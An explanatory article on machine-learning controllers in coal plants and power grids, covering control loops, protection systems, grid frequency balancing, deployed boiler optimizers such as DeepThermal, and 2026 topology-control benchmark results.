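# Machine-learning controllers in power plants and grids: cyberattacks, human supervision and certification

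## How power plants and grids are controlled

A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's actions using a rule derived from data or from trial and error in a simulator, rather than one written by an engineer. Such software can set the valves and fans of a power-plant boiler, and researchers are testing it for switching lines and dispatching generators on the grid. The attraction is efficiency. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a 0.5% gain in combustion efficiency saves a 600-megawatt coal unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. The worry is that plants and grids are dangerous, tightly coupled and attractive to attackers, and that nobody can read a learned rule the way an engineer reads a conventional one.

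The risk from a machine-learning component depends on what it measures, what it can control, how fast it acts, and which other equipment can override it. Most of this is ordinary control engineering, much of it older than machine learning.

### The feedback loop

In a coal plant, steam that leaves the boiler too cool makes the turbine waste fuel, while steam that is too hot weakens the metal of the pipes and blades. Operators might therefore choose a target temperature, or setpoint, of 540 °C. A sensor measures the steam's temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and calculates a correction. An actuator then makes the correction, in this case a valve that sprays cooling water into the steam. The temperature changes, and the sensor measures it again.

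NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same loop of parts in its 2023 guide to operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and drive physical processes. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the output returns as an input. In open-loop control, the settings stay as they were set whatever the process does, and in manual mode people do all the controlling.

The commonest rule for working out the correction is PID, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Let *e* be the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The controller then moves the valve by

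*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫ *e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

The proportional term opens the valve further when the present error is larger. Used alone, it usually leaves some error, because the valve needs an error to hold it open. The integral term adds up past error and keeps adjusting the valve until the remaining error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. An engineer tunes three numbers, the *K*s, and can say what each does.

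Model predictive control, the other standard method, involves more computation. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict what various sequences of moves would do over, say, the next few minutes. It picks the sequence that best meets its objective while staying within the limits, makes only the first move, then measures again and repeats the calculation.

A coal unit has 70 to 100 major continuous control variables. Zhan and colleagues argue that neither method can handle them all together, so engineers divide the boiler into small sub-systems and optimise each separately. The researchers were building a replacement, and users of model predictive control might rate that method more highly. The researchers also report that most coal plants still run semi-automatically and rely heavily on their operators' experience, which leaves room for improvement even if the existing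 methods work better than they argue.

Control loops can also be nested. For example, a slow loop that manages the whole boiler can compute the steam-temperature setpoint, and a fast loop at the spray valve then keeps the steam at that temperature. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

### From the sensor to the office network

The computer that runs a few control loops beside the equipment is often a programmable logic controller (PLC). A distributed control system (DCS) connects the controllers at one site. Its supervisory computer sends them setpoints and collects their data, while operators watch and make adjustments from screens. A grid covers too large an area for a DCS, so its operators use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers measurements from remote substations by cable, fibre, radio or satellite and sends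 commands back. A plant's DCS also exchanges data with the grid's SCADA system, since the plant has to produce what the grid needs.

Engineers sort all this equipment using the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the physical process up to the company's offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes the levels and lists established and possible uses of AI at each.

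| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data for training |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Early detection of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past measurements), production management systems | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
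| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for business work, analysis of data exported from the plant |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column detects, predicts or recommends. A model acts directly on the process only at level 1, where its role is small. A learned controller that sets the valves across a whole boiler has a much larger role.

The levels also guide network defence. NIST recommends firewalls that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office machine at level 4 cannot directly reach anything at level 2 or below. Some sites also install a unidirectional gateway, hardware that lets data travel only one way. A learned controller is awkward to fit into this scheme because the stored data and computing power for training tend to be at level 3 and above, while the valves are at level 0, and somebody has to build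 a path between them.

### Why protection stays separate

A controller keeps a process in the state its operators want. A protection system has the simpler job of tripping a machine or disconnecting a line once a physical limit is passed, whatever the controller commands. On the grid, protective relays do this. FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, describes relays that measure current, voltage and frequency, detect values that indicate a fault, and signal a circuit breaker to disconnect the faulty element. Some industrial plants, including nuclear ones, have a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and actuators bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold.

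A high-temperature trip that is separate from the controller can still act when the controller fails. Suppose the steam-temperature sensor sticks at 530 °C, below the setpoint. The controller closes the spray valve to warm the steam, and the real temperature climbs. A trip that relied on the same sensor would not act, but one with its own sensor and logic would, because the fault does not affect it. A separate trip could also act if the controller had a programming mistake or an intruder had broken into it.

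Safety systems used to have no connection to the control network, but NIST notes that some modern ones exchange data with the control system, which gives operators a fuller view of the plant. Protective relays can also report to SCADA, though in most cases their local programming lets them act without instructions from the control centre. This independence gives less protection than full isolation if an attacker can change the relay's settings over the same link.

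Tripping also has drawbacks. Disconnecting a large generator protects the generator but leaves the rest of the grid short of power. A relay that responds to heavy load as if it were a fault disconnects a sound line just when it is needed. FERC calls a relay's ability to avoid tripping under load "loadability".

### What the grid operator balances

The generators in an interconnected grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that writes North America's reliability standards, treats each grid as a single large machine whose speed is the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the plants supply more than customers draw, the rotors speed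 up and the frequency rises.

Generators make the first correction locally. A governor on each machine measures the frequency and raises the machine's output when the frequency falls. It behaves much like the proportional term of a PID controller and shares its weakness, in that it stops the fall but leaves the frequency a little low. The control centre has to finish the job. A program called automatic generation control computes an error for its own area:

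area control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The bias *B*, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, expresses how much the area must help its neighbours hold the frequency. In an example from NERC, which leaves aside small corrections for meter and clock errors, an area with a bias of −50 has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first bracket gives −10 MW and the frequency term −5, so the error is −10 − (−5) = −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high. Automatic generation control then sends power plants raise or lower signals, or new setpoints. This feedback loop works like the boiler's, except that the measurements arrive over SCADA from distant meters, typically every two to six seconds.

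Voltage needs separate attention because it varies from place to place. On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States, and automatic attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review* found that relays and breakers cleared every fault correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. But nearby data centres had their own protection, much of it set to switch to backup power after several voltage dips within a minute. This protection also worked as its owners intended, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. With less power flowing, the voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it back down.

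The third quantity is the loading of lines. Current heats a conductor, and a hot line stretches and sags. Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot assign it to a particular line. They relieve an overloaded line by changing which plants generate or which lines are in service.

All three quantities are subject to a rule that engineers call N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one major element, such as a generator, a line or a transformer. The rule limits how the grid can run even when nothing has failed. For example, suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 500 MW, and 800 MW is flowing across the pair. Each line carries 400 MW, which is within its limit, but if one fails, the other must carry all 800 MW. The safe limit for the pair is therefore 500 MW, and any program that checks only present flows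 will overestimate it. For generation, NERC compares the requirement to that of a water utility, which needs enough standby pumping capacity to replace its largest running pump if it works alone, but can share that capacity if it connects to its neighbours.

How well N-1 protects a grid depends on which single events planners include. NERC points out that they have prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not for the sudden loss of so much demand. A larger loss of demand occurred on 22 July 2026, when the failure of one line in Virginia led data centres to drop about 3,800 MW. PJM, the region's grid operator, cut generation and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes that the standard allows.

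| What acts | Timescale | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and breakers clearing a fault | 42–66 milliseconds | NERC, July 2024 faults |
| Control loops in a plant | Milliseconds to minutes per cycle | NIST |
| Inertia of spinning machines | 0–12 seconds | NERC |
| Governors and other local frequency response | 10–60 seconds, beginning within the first few | NERC |
| Automatic generation control and dispatchers' adjustments | 1–10 minutes | NERC |
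| Rescheduling of plants and reserves | 10 minutes to hours | NERC |

Europe stages its response in the same way. UCTE's *Policy 1* (2009), from the association that then coordinated the continental grid, sets out a joint response within seconds, a correction by the responsible operators over minutes, and then rescheduled generation. The important break is between the first two stages. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) places the fast response in devices that rely on local measurements, and the slower one in manual or automated dispatch from a central system. A relay's decision in 42 milliseconds is too fast for anyone to approve, but a person can take part in the slower response.

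### What makes a controller learned

Reinforcement learning, the training method behind *DeepThermal*, rewards a controller for the results of its actions. The state is the information available at a given moment, which for the boiler in *DeepThermal* means the chemistry of the coal and readings of temperature, pressure, air and water. An action is an adjustment to something the controller is allowed to move, such as a valve or baffle. The reward is a score for the outcome. Zhan and colleagues set it at 0.8 times combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides. The policy, written π(*s*), is the function that takes a state and returns an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

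A boiler that burns efficiently and then bursts is no use, so the designers added costs for breaking limits on load, internal pressure and temperature. In their formulation, training seeks

the policy π that maximises *R*(π), subject to *C*(π) ≤ *l*

where *R* is the expected total reward, *C* the expected total of the weighted costs, and *l* a threshold. The constraint is weaker than it may look. It limits an average over time and over several kinds of violation added together, so a policy can satisfy it and still push the furnace pressure past its limit on a particular afternoon.

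The state is also incomplete, because the policy has only sensor readings, and parts of a boiler are too hot and too highly pressurised for sensors to capture fully. *DeepThermal*'s developers trained it on logs of what human operators had done, supplemented by a simulator that they fitted to the same logs and describe as imperfect. They did not let it experiment on a live boiler because a bad policy could do serious damage.

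A learned controller differs from a PID loop mainly in how values are chosen, though a neural network also has vastly more adjustable parameters than PID's three. A PID loop holds a value that a person chose, while a learned controller picks whatever values score best and may neglect anything the score leaves out.

### How much authority the model has

The same policy can be harmless or hazardous depending on how its output reaches the process. In the earlier example of steam at 540 °C, the model might compute that 535 °C would be better. In advisory mode, it displays this recommendation and an operator decides whether to enter the number. With authority over setpoints, it writes 535 into the existing PID loop, which still moves the spray valve. With direct control of actuators, it bypasses the PID loop and commands the valve to open by a certain percentage.

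Setpoint control and direct actuation both count as closed-loop mode when no operator approves each action. Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any control that uses feedback. CISA distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which influences control directly. It advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. This advice is practical for a setpoint that changes every few minutes, but an operator has no time to approve a valve command that changes every second and can only watch the results and step in.

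The safeguards against a bad output therefore depend on the model's role. With an advisory model, the safeguards are the operator, then the PID loop, then the protection system. If a model drives the valve directly, only the protection system remains, unless engineers add further checks. If a model changes setpoints, the PID loop and the protection system both remain, but the PID loop is a weaker barrier than it appears. It smooths the change and keeps the valve movements sensible, but it holds a dangerous setpoint just as accurately as a safe one.

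## Learned controllers in use and on trial

For more than twenty years, coal plants have let neural networks adjust their boilers without an operator approving each change. Emerson (2003), a maker of plant control systems, announced that such a network was optimizing two units at the C.P. Crane station in Baltimore in closed-loop mode, and claimed that it had cut their nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions by 25%. Reinforcement learning came to power plants later, and DeepThermal, an early example, only gave advice. In this year's grid studies, the learned controllers switched lines in simulators.

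### Neural networks that tune boilers

The older systems, called combustion optimizers, have two parts. A neural network fitted to plant records predicts how the boiler will respond to given settings, for instance how much NOx it will emit. A search program then tries many settings on the network and picks the combination with the best predicted result. According to POWER Magazine, the optimizer then calculates biases, or offsets, for dampers, burner tilts and air flows, and adjusts the plant's DCS to match, continuously and without operator action. If the DCS's own rule would open a damper to 40%, for example, a bias of 3 points makes it 43%.

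People wrote the objective and the search here, and only the prediction is learned from data. But the search relies on the prediction, so an error in the network can still cause a wrong damper position.

The same software can run with different degrees of authority. Modern Power Systems describes GNOCIS Plus, an optimizer installed at the Mawan power station, which can either adjust the combustion settings itself or advise operators on them. A plant can move from advisory to closed-loop mode without buying a new model, so an inspector cannot tell from the product alone whether it is controlling the settings or only advising on them.

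The number of such systems running today is uncertain. An undated estimate from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, put the number of optimization systems at fossil-fuel plants at 100 to 130, based on contacts with 15 utilities. NS Energy reported that one neural-network product, NeuSIGHT, was at more than 25 sites, mostly in closed loop, though the article reads like the vendor's own account. The IEA Clean Coal Centre's *Advanced sensors and smart controls for coal-fired power plant* covers seven commercial systems, from companies including ABB, Emerson and Siemens. These figures are old and overlap, but they show that closed-loop neural networks were an ordinary commercial product well before the present interest in AI.

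### DeepThermal

DeepThermal's policy computes settings directly from readings, so it does not need to search for them during use. The developers did that search during training.

Zhan and colleagues started with one to two years of operating records from each plant, and left out older ones because equipment behaves differently as it wears. Each boiler had more than 700 relevant sensors besides its 70 to 100 control variables. They merged sensors that measured much the same thing and controls that worked in the same way, which left 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 actions. With one record every 20 to 30 seconds, a plant typically supplied one to two million examples, each containing the plant's state, the operators' action and what happened next.

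The team used these records to train a simulator, a recurrent neural network that retains information from earlier steps. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state, the reward and the penalties for breaking limits. Its blocks are arranged in the order of the plant's process. The first models the coal-pulverizing mills and passes a summary to the furnace block, which passes its own summary to the steam block. The simulator's typical prediction error was 0.00065 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.0017 for a standard recurrent network.

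That is a good result, but it covers only the kinds of action that operators took. A policy meant to outperform the operators has to take actions they did not, and the records cannot be used to check the simulator's predictions for those. Training also tends to favour actions whose benefits the simulator overestimates. If the simulator mistakenly predicts a large gain from an unusual combination of air valve settings, training will steer the policy towards that combination.

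DeepThermal therefore filters the simulated data in two stages. The first adds small random disturbances to the simulator's input and measures how much its output scatters. If the scatter is above a threshold, training discards that simulated step. The second stage uses another neural network to estimate how common the combination of state and action is in the plant's records. Steps that resemble the records keep their full reward *r*. Unusual ones stay in the training data with a lower reward:

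*r*′ = *r* / (1 + *κ* · max(0, *l*p − *p*))

Here *p* is the estimated density of similar records, *l*p is the threshold below which a step counts as unusual, and *κ* sets the severity of the penalty. For instance, with *κ* = 5, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward. The policy can still learn an unfamiliar move, but only if the simulator predicts a very high reward for it.

In tests on simulated walking robots, Zhan and colleagues found that loose filter thresholds worked better where the simulator was accurate, and stricter ones where it was poor. Engineers setting the filter for a boiler would have to judge the simulator's accuracy in conditions they have little data about.

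The policy then trains on a mixture of real and simulated steps. Training weighs the expected reward *R* against the expected cost *C* and its threshold *l* by maximising a single quantity,

*R*(π) − *λ* · (*C*(π) − *l*)

and adjusting the multiplier *λ* as it goes. While the predicted cost is above *l*, *λ* rises and violations become more expensive. Once the cost is below *l*, *λ* falls towards zero and the policy can concentrate on efficiency. The developers tested this on a simulated running robot, where the total cost stayed under each of the three limits they tried. For the boilers they report safe operation at all four plants, but no count of how often a limit was broken, which matters because the constraint covers only an average.

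DeepThermal shows its recommendations to operators on a screen in the control room. For each control, the screen displays the current value and, below it, the recommended value, coloured red if the gap is large and yellow if it is moderate. The operator decides what to change. Operators also enter information that the sensors do not supply, such as the chemistry of the coal, so an outdated or mistyped coal analysis could distort the recommendations. The design allows engineers to retrain the policy every few months as the equipment ages.

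In the trials, an operator adjusted the boiler as recommended, usually for 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers compared combustion efficiency with its starting value. At the Nanning plant, the largest gains were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points, at loads of 270, 290 and 310 MW. At Langfang, they were 0.65, 0.56 and 0.51 points, at 200, 250 and 300 MW. The largest gain overall, from 93.34% to 93.99%, would save about 0.7% of the coal needed for the same heat.

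These trials are weak tests of a plausible effect. Efficiency fluctuates, so the maximum over an hour will usually be above the starting value even if nobody does anything. There was no comparison period without the advice, and an operator taking part in a trial may be more attentive than usual. The improvements in other readings are weaker evidence than they seem, because plants commonly calculate combustion efficiency from such measurements. In one Langfang trial, for example, the unburned carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. The estimate of 4,000 tons of coal a year assumes that a gain of 0.5% lasts all year. An hour's trial cannot establish that, or show how often operators follow the advice on an ordinary night shift.

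By the time the paper appeared, the system had been deployed in four large Chinese coal plants, and industry experts had checked and accepted it. Zhan and colleagues believed it was the first use of offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded data, for a critical industrial control task. The system relied more fully on learning than the combustion optimizers did, but it had less authority than many of them.

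### The Utah optimizer

Between 2019 and 2023, a team led by the University of Utah rebuilt the older kind of optimizer for Unit 1 of PacifiCorp's Hunter coal plant, whose output keeps changing. Engineers designed boilers like this one to run steadily at high load, but wind and solar power now force them to vary their output with the market. Stewart, Moran and colleagues report in *Creating an Advanced Sensor Network to Calculate Real-time, Mass-weighted Flue Gas Composition* that the standard deviation of Hunter's load rose by 160% after the plant joined a regional balancing market. They cite evidence that such changes in load can raise a plant's heat rate, the fuel energy it burns per kilowatt-hour, by up to 30%.

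A steady-state optimizer does badly during ramping because it picks the best settings for boiler conditions that may have changed by the time the settings take effect. The Utah system also predicts the transition and plans a sequence of adjustments through it. *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, a 2021 progress presentation by Powell, Fry and colleagues, describes how the system's parts fit together.

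The team first needed a reliable way to measure what it wanted to improve, because flue gas leaves the furnace poorly mixed and a single probe can give a misleading reading. The researchers installed grids of probes for composition, temperature and gas velocity, and weighted the readings by how much gas flowed past each probe. Stewart and colleagues found 38% more variation across the grid during load changes than in steady running. They also found that air leakage in the heater that warms the combustion air rose from 2.8% to 5.1% after a load change, an increase the plant's controls previously could not detect.

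The researchers compared ten methods of forecasting NOx over sixty time steps and found that a gated recurrent unit, another network with memory, was the most accurate and stable. A separate self-tuning controller handled short-term regulation. Over one week it held steam temperature to a standard deviation of 5 °F, compared with 8 °F in a week under the plant's existing DCS, although the load may have differed between the two weeks. The optimizer was minimising NOx at that stage because the team did not yet have a reliable live value for heat rate.

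The project's final report describes a closed-loop system and gives these results:

- about 2.0% better efficiency than unoptimized operation, measured as fuel burned per megawatt-hour
- NOx emission rates at least 10% better than with static optimization
- steadier temperatures, by 12% on average and 58% at best
- steadier load, by up to 35%

The efficiency figure is measured against an easier baseline than the NOx figure. Hunter had already used neural-network optimization to reduce emissions, so a plant upgrading from an older optimizer would probably gain less than 2%. The project also added sensors and a new temperature controller, and the 2% figure does not separate their effects from the network's.

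Other figures from the same circle are mostly lower. Blackburn's *Dynamic machine learning-based optimization algorithm to improve boiler efficiency*, a simulation study from the University of Utah, reported an improvement of at most 0.953% over the unoptimized case, worth $991,000 a year. Griffin, whose software platform hosts the Utah optimizer, claimed in POWER Magazine that its existing systems improve heat rate by 0.5% to 1%. Powell and colleagues reported a higher figure, 4.58%, but as a best case in simulation. A gain of 0.5% to 1% seems a safer expectation for an ordinary unit, and 2% may be right for one that cycles as much as Hunter.

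According to the final report, similar methods were already running at five other US units, with six more scheduled. The Utah optimizer, running in closed-loop mode, therefore went beyond a demonstration before the project ended.

### What newer systems are allowed to do

Siemens Energy has installed closed-loop optimizers on two of the three 800-megawatt units at Jeffrey Energy Center, a coal plant. Turbomachinery Magazine's *AI, ML Talks at POWERGEN 2024 with Siemens Energy, Jeffrey Energy Center* (2024) reports a conference session where the vendor and a plant engineer said the optimizer had cut the water sprayed into the main steam by 85% and into the reheated steam by 22%. Less spray means the boiler produces steam closer to the right temperature in the first place, which should help efficiency, but they gave no figure for fuel saved. The optimizer modifies the plant's distributed control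 system (DCS) rather than replacing it.

Its models also keep updating themselves from live data. Before normal use, engineers made changes through the optimizer, watched how the unit reacted and tuned the model accordingly. A year later the plant is running a somewhat different model. This is an improvement if the model has correctly followed a slow change in the coal, but the more the model changes, the less the original tests show about the present controller.

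Learned models also control smaller parts of a plant. *Operational Hybrid Neural Network Model for NO Forecast and Control* (Chu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network used to predict NOx and control ammonia injection on a 1-gigawatt unit at a working coal plant. Ammonia turns NOx into nitrogen and water, but any excess passes through unreacted. NETL, a US government energy laboratory, worked with West Virginia University to apply reinforcement learning to the same task, and reports that the method tracked the NOx setpoint better than standard controls. The laboratory says the method could reduce costs and emissions, but does not claim to have deployed it in a plant.

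Elsewhere, operators still make the changes themselves. POWER Magazine describes a neural-network system that recommends settings to improve heat rate. Engineers add hard limits after training, such as a maximum steam temperature or a minimum oxygen level, and the software filters or adjusts any recommendation that would break them. This is stricter than DeepThermal's training constraint because it applies to each recommendation separately. However, the software checks only the listed limits, so a bad combination of individually permitted settings can still get through.

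This year's grid announcements concern planning and operator support more than control. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. Funding is an early step towards deployment, and "manage" could mean anything from forecasting to issuing switching commands.

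BDC Magazine's *Siemens’ Gridscale X redefines system operations and agentic transmission planning* (2026), which carries a Siemens announcement, describes AI agents that automate transmission-planning studies. Siemens claims that its redesigned software cuts response times for connection studies by up to 50%. An error in a study could lead a utility to approve a connection that the grid cannot support, but engineers would have months to find it. The agents do not open breakers, though Siemens has larger ambitions and presents its platform as a foundation for "autonomous, resilient grids".

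### Rerouting power at a substation

Researchers have tested learned controllers most publicly on the grid task of topology control, which means changing how the network is connected so that power takes different paths. The simplest form is to switch a line in or out, and a subtler form is to change the connections inside a substation.

In a substation, lines, generators and customers' loads connect to heavy conductors called busbars. Each substation in the simulated grids has two, and a switch can join them into one electrical junction. If a line leaving the substation is overloaded, an operator can move it to the second busbar, together with one lightly loaded incoming line, and open the switch between the bars. The outgoing line then carries only what that incoming line delivers, and the rest of the power flows through other lines. No power plant has to change its output, so this usually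 costs less than redispatch, in which some generators produce more and others less. But the rerouted power may overload other lines, and the split leaves the network with fewer alternative paths if something else fails.

The difficulty is the number of choices. A substation with six connected elements allows 2⁶ = 64 ways of assigning them to two busbars, or 32 if mirror images count once. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, count 203 distinct actions on a grid of only 14 substations. Counting only one action at a time, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, work with 73,357 on a 118-substation grid.

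### The Learning to Run a Power Network benchmark

Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN, is a series of competitions in which software takes the operator's place on a simulated grid. It ran annually from 2019 to 2023, and a European project, AI4RealNet, held another edition in 2026. The software receives the state of the grid every five simulated minutes and may switch lines, reconfigure substations, redispatch generators, curtail wind and solar output, or use storage.

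*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the 2026 edition. A line can stay overloaded for three steps before it trips, but it trips at once if it carries more than twice its limit. After the program changes a line or substation, it must wait three steps before changing that element again. In each of three regions, it may rearrange one substation and switch one line per step. A simulated opponent also disconnects lines in each region, about every 32 hours and for two hours on average. The opponent is four times as likely to pick the most heavily loaded line on its list as the least loaded.

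A scenario lasts a week. It ends early if the power-flow equations no longer have a solution, which the benchmark counts as a blackout, or if the generators cannot meet the schedule the program has given them. The time steps are too long to represent how governors respond to a change in frequency, so a good result shows that a program can manage line loadings over hours and days but is little evidence of how it would perform in the seconds after a fault.

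### The 2026 results

Zetto and colleagues adapted AlphaZero, the method DeepMind used to master chess and Go. It combines a neural network with a tree search, which simulates possible moves and the moves that could follow them, mostly along the promising branches. They ran it on the 14-substation grid in four-week scenarios of 8,064 steps each.

| Controller | Average share of the four weeks survived |
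|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, a basic reinforcement-learning method | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, changing generation | 20.7% |
| PPO, changing topology | 40.3% |
| PPO with tuned rewards and hand-written rules | 91.80% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 92.83% |
| The same search with a simpler reward | 98.43% |

The deep Q-network did much worse than doing nothing, so a poorly trained controller can be worse than none. The rise from 40.3% to 91.80% came from a more developed form of PPO that included human-written rules. The simpler reward gives one point for each step the grid survives and nothing otherwise. It beat formulas that also scored efficiency or spare capacity, perhaps because those steered training away from moves that look bad at first but save the grid later. The top figures average the best point reached in each of four training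 runs, so they slightly overstate performance.

Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient. Their best agents still needed rules from people, such as one that takes no action until a line reaches 98% of its limit. The search also did almost as well without guidance from a trained network (7,220 steps) as with it (7,250 steps), and needed less training. They suggest that the intelligence in grid control may come more from the search and the physics than from the learned policy.

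Dogoulis and Cordy make a better case for learning. They trained a neural network to predict how heavily the lines would be loaded after each possible action. Their controller uses these predictions to shortlist actions, and a learned policy chooses from the shortlist. On the 14-substation grid, the controller lasted the full week of 2,017 steps. A program that simulated every action before choosing also lasted the week, but took about six times as long. On a 36-substation grid, the controller lasted 1,774 steps, compared with 1,391 for plain PPO.

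The 118-substation grid was much harder. On average, over only five test scenarios, plain PPO survived 113 steps, the new method survived 435, and a specialised agent adapted from the winning 2023 entry survived 718. The new method was limited to one topology action at a time, which partly explains why it trailed the specialised agent. Still, it lasted only about a day and a half out of seven, which a perfect score on the smallest grid did not predict.

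Krame Kadurha and colleagues left learned decision rules out of their final controller altogether. It first screens possible actions with a fast approximation. To estimate the flow on line ℓ if line *e* were disconnected, it uses

new flow on ℓ = present flow on ℓ + *L* × present flow on *e*

where *L* is the share of *e*'s power that moves to ℓ, worked out from the electrical properties of the network. In the earlier example of two identical lines carrying 400 MW each, with no other route, *L* is 1 and the remaining line carries 800 MW. If other routes took 40% of the displaced power, *L* would be 0.6 and the line would carry 640 MW. The controller adds candidates from a library of substation arrangements and from an optimization of generation and storage. It then simulates the effects of the candidates over the next ten minutes with the full power-flow equations, and picks the one that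 scores best on overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch cost.

This controller completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks on a 118-substation grid, partly by exploiting a rule specific to the benchmark. The simulated opponent cancels an attack in a region if any line on its list there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In a separate set of 764 runs, it completed 706 with this trick and 679 without it, while a program that did nothing completed 152, so the trick accounts for little of the result. It might do harm against an attacker who did not follow that rule, because disconnecting lines leaves the grid with fewer spare paths.

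While developing the controller, Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in three places. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score, the best network for ranking actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and a policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. They also trained classifiers to pick the action most likely to keep the grid running after a later outage. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers reasonably limit their conclusion to the models and data they tested. They were building a strong conventional controller, and the same effort spent on the learned parts might have produced better results.

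Speed is the usual reason for using a learned controller, but a weak one on these grids. A trained network can respond without simulating thousands of alternatives, but the conventional controller took less than 0.77 seconds for 99% of its decisions and 10.2 seconds for the slowest, with five minutes available. Simulation could become too slow on real transmission networks, which can have thousands of nodes, so learning may yet prove useful for choosing what to simulate. For now, a grid operator who wants automatic switching has a good alternative to learning, and an engineer can inspect the reasons for each of its actions. In a coal plant, the alternatives to a model fitted to records are weaker, because nobody has equations for the furnace as good as those for power flow.

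| System | Task | Authority | Real or simulated | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson optimizer, C.P. Crane (Emerson) | Boiler combustion | Closed loop | Real, two units | NOx down 25% (vendor's claim) |
| DeepThermal (Zhan and colleagues) | Boiler combustion | Advisory | Real, four plants | Maximum gains of 0.31–0.65 points in combustion efficiency, in short trials |
| Utah optimizer (final report) | Efficiency and NOx under changing load | Closed loop | Real, with similar methods at five other units | About 2.0% less fuel per MWh than unoptimized operation (developers' figure) |
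| Siemens optimizer, Jeffrey (Turbomachinery Magazine) | Combustion, steam temperature, soot removal | Closed loop, modifying the DCS | Real, two units | Main-steam spray down 85%, reheat spray down 22% (vendor's and plant's claim) |
| Ammonia control (NETL) | NOx removal | Automatic control, under research | No plant deployment claimed | Better setpoint tracking than standard controls |
| Gridscale X (BDC Magazine) | Transmission planning | None over the live grid | Commercial software | Response times for connection studies cut by up to 50% (vendor's claim) |
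| AlphaZero-style agent (Zetto and colleagues) | Topology control | Closed loop | Simulated, 14 substations | Survived 98.43% of four weeks on average |
| Risk-informed agent (Dogoulis and Cordy) | Topology control | Closed loop | Simulated, up to 118 substations | On the largest grid, 435 steps of 2,017; a specialised agent lasted 718 |
| Rollout controller, no learned decision rule (Krame Kadurha and colleagues) | Topology and dispatch | Closed loop | Simulated, 118 substations | Completed 189 of 208 weeks |

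## How a learned controller fails without an attacker

A learned controller can make bad decisions even when nobody has tampered with it. The plant may start burning a different coal, the training simulator may have modeled the furnace inaccurately, or the reward may omit something operators need. These faults can look alike on a control-room screen, but they have different causes and need different fixes. An attacker who understands them can cause some of them deliberately.

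### When the plant or grid changes

Training fits a policy to a certain range of conditions. In use, the conditions may differ from those in training, which engineers call distribution shift. For example, a plant's records might cover coal with 8% to 12% moisture, and then a delivery arrives at 18%. Wetter coal takes more heat to dry and burns less hot, but the policy has no examples of coal this wet and may choose an air flow that suited drier coal. The setting looks ordinary, and the first sign of trouble may be extra unburned carbon in the ash.

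On a grid, the change may be in the layout. In the earlier two-line example, the remaining line carried 640 MW after the other failed, because other routes took the rest of the power. If those routes are out of service for maintenance, the remaining line must carry all 800 MW. The policy may receive the status of every line as an input, but if those routes were in service throughout training, it could not have learned what a change in their status means.

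In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested policies under changed conditions on a simulated 118-node grid, where a policy switches 54 generators on and off and sets their output. They trained one policy to reduce operating cost alone, and another with added penalties for overloading lines and running short of reserve. In separate tests, they then cut the lines' ratings to 85%, as a utility might on a hot day, and raised demand by 15%.

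| Training | Operating cost per day | Overload rate, normal conditions | Line ratings cut to 85% | Demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | £1.58 million | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Cost with penalties | £3.50 million | 6% | 16% | 9% |

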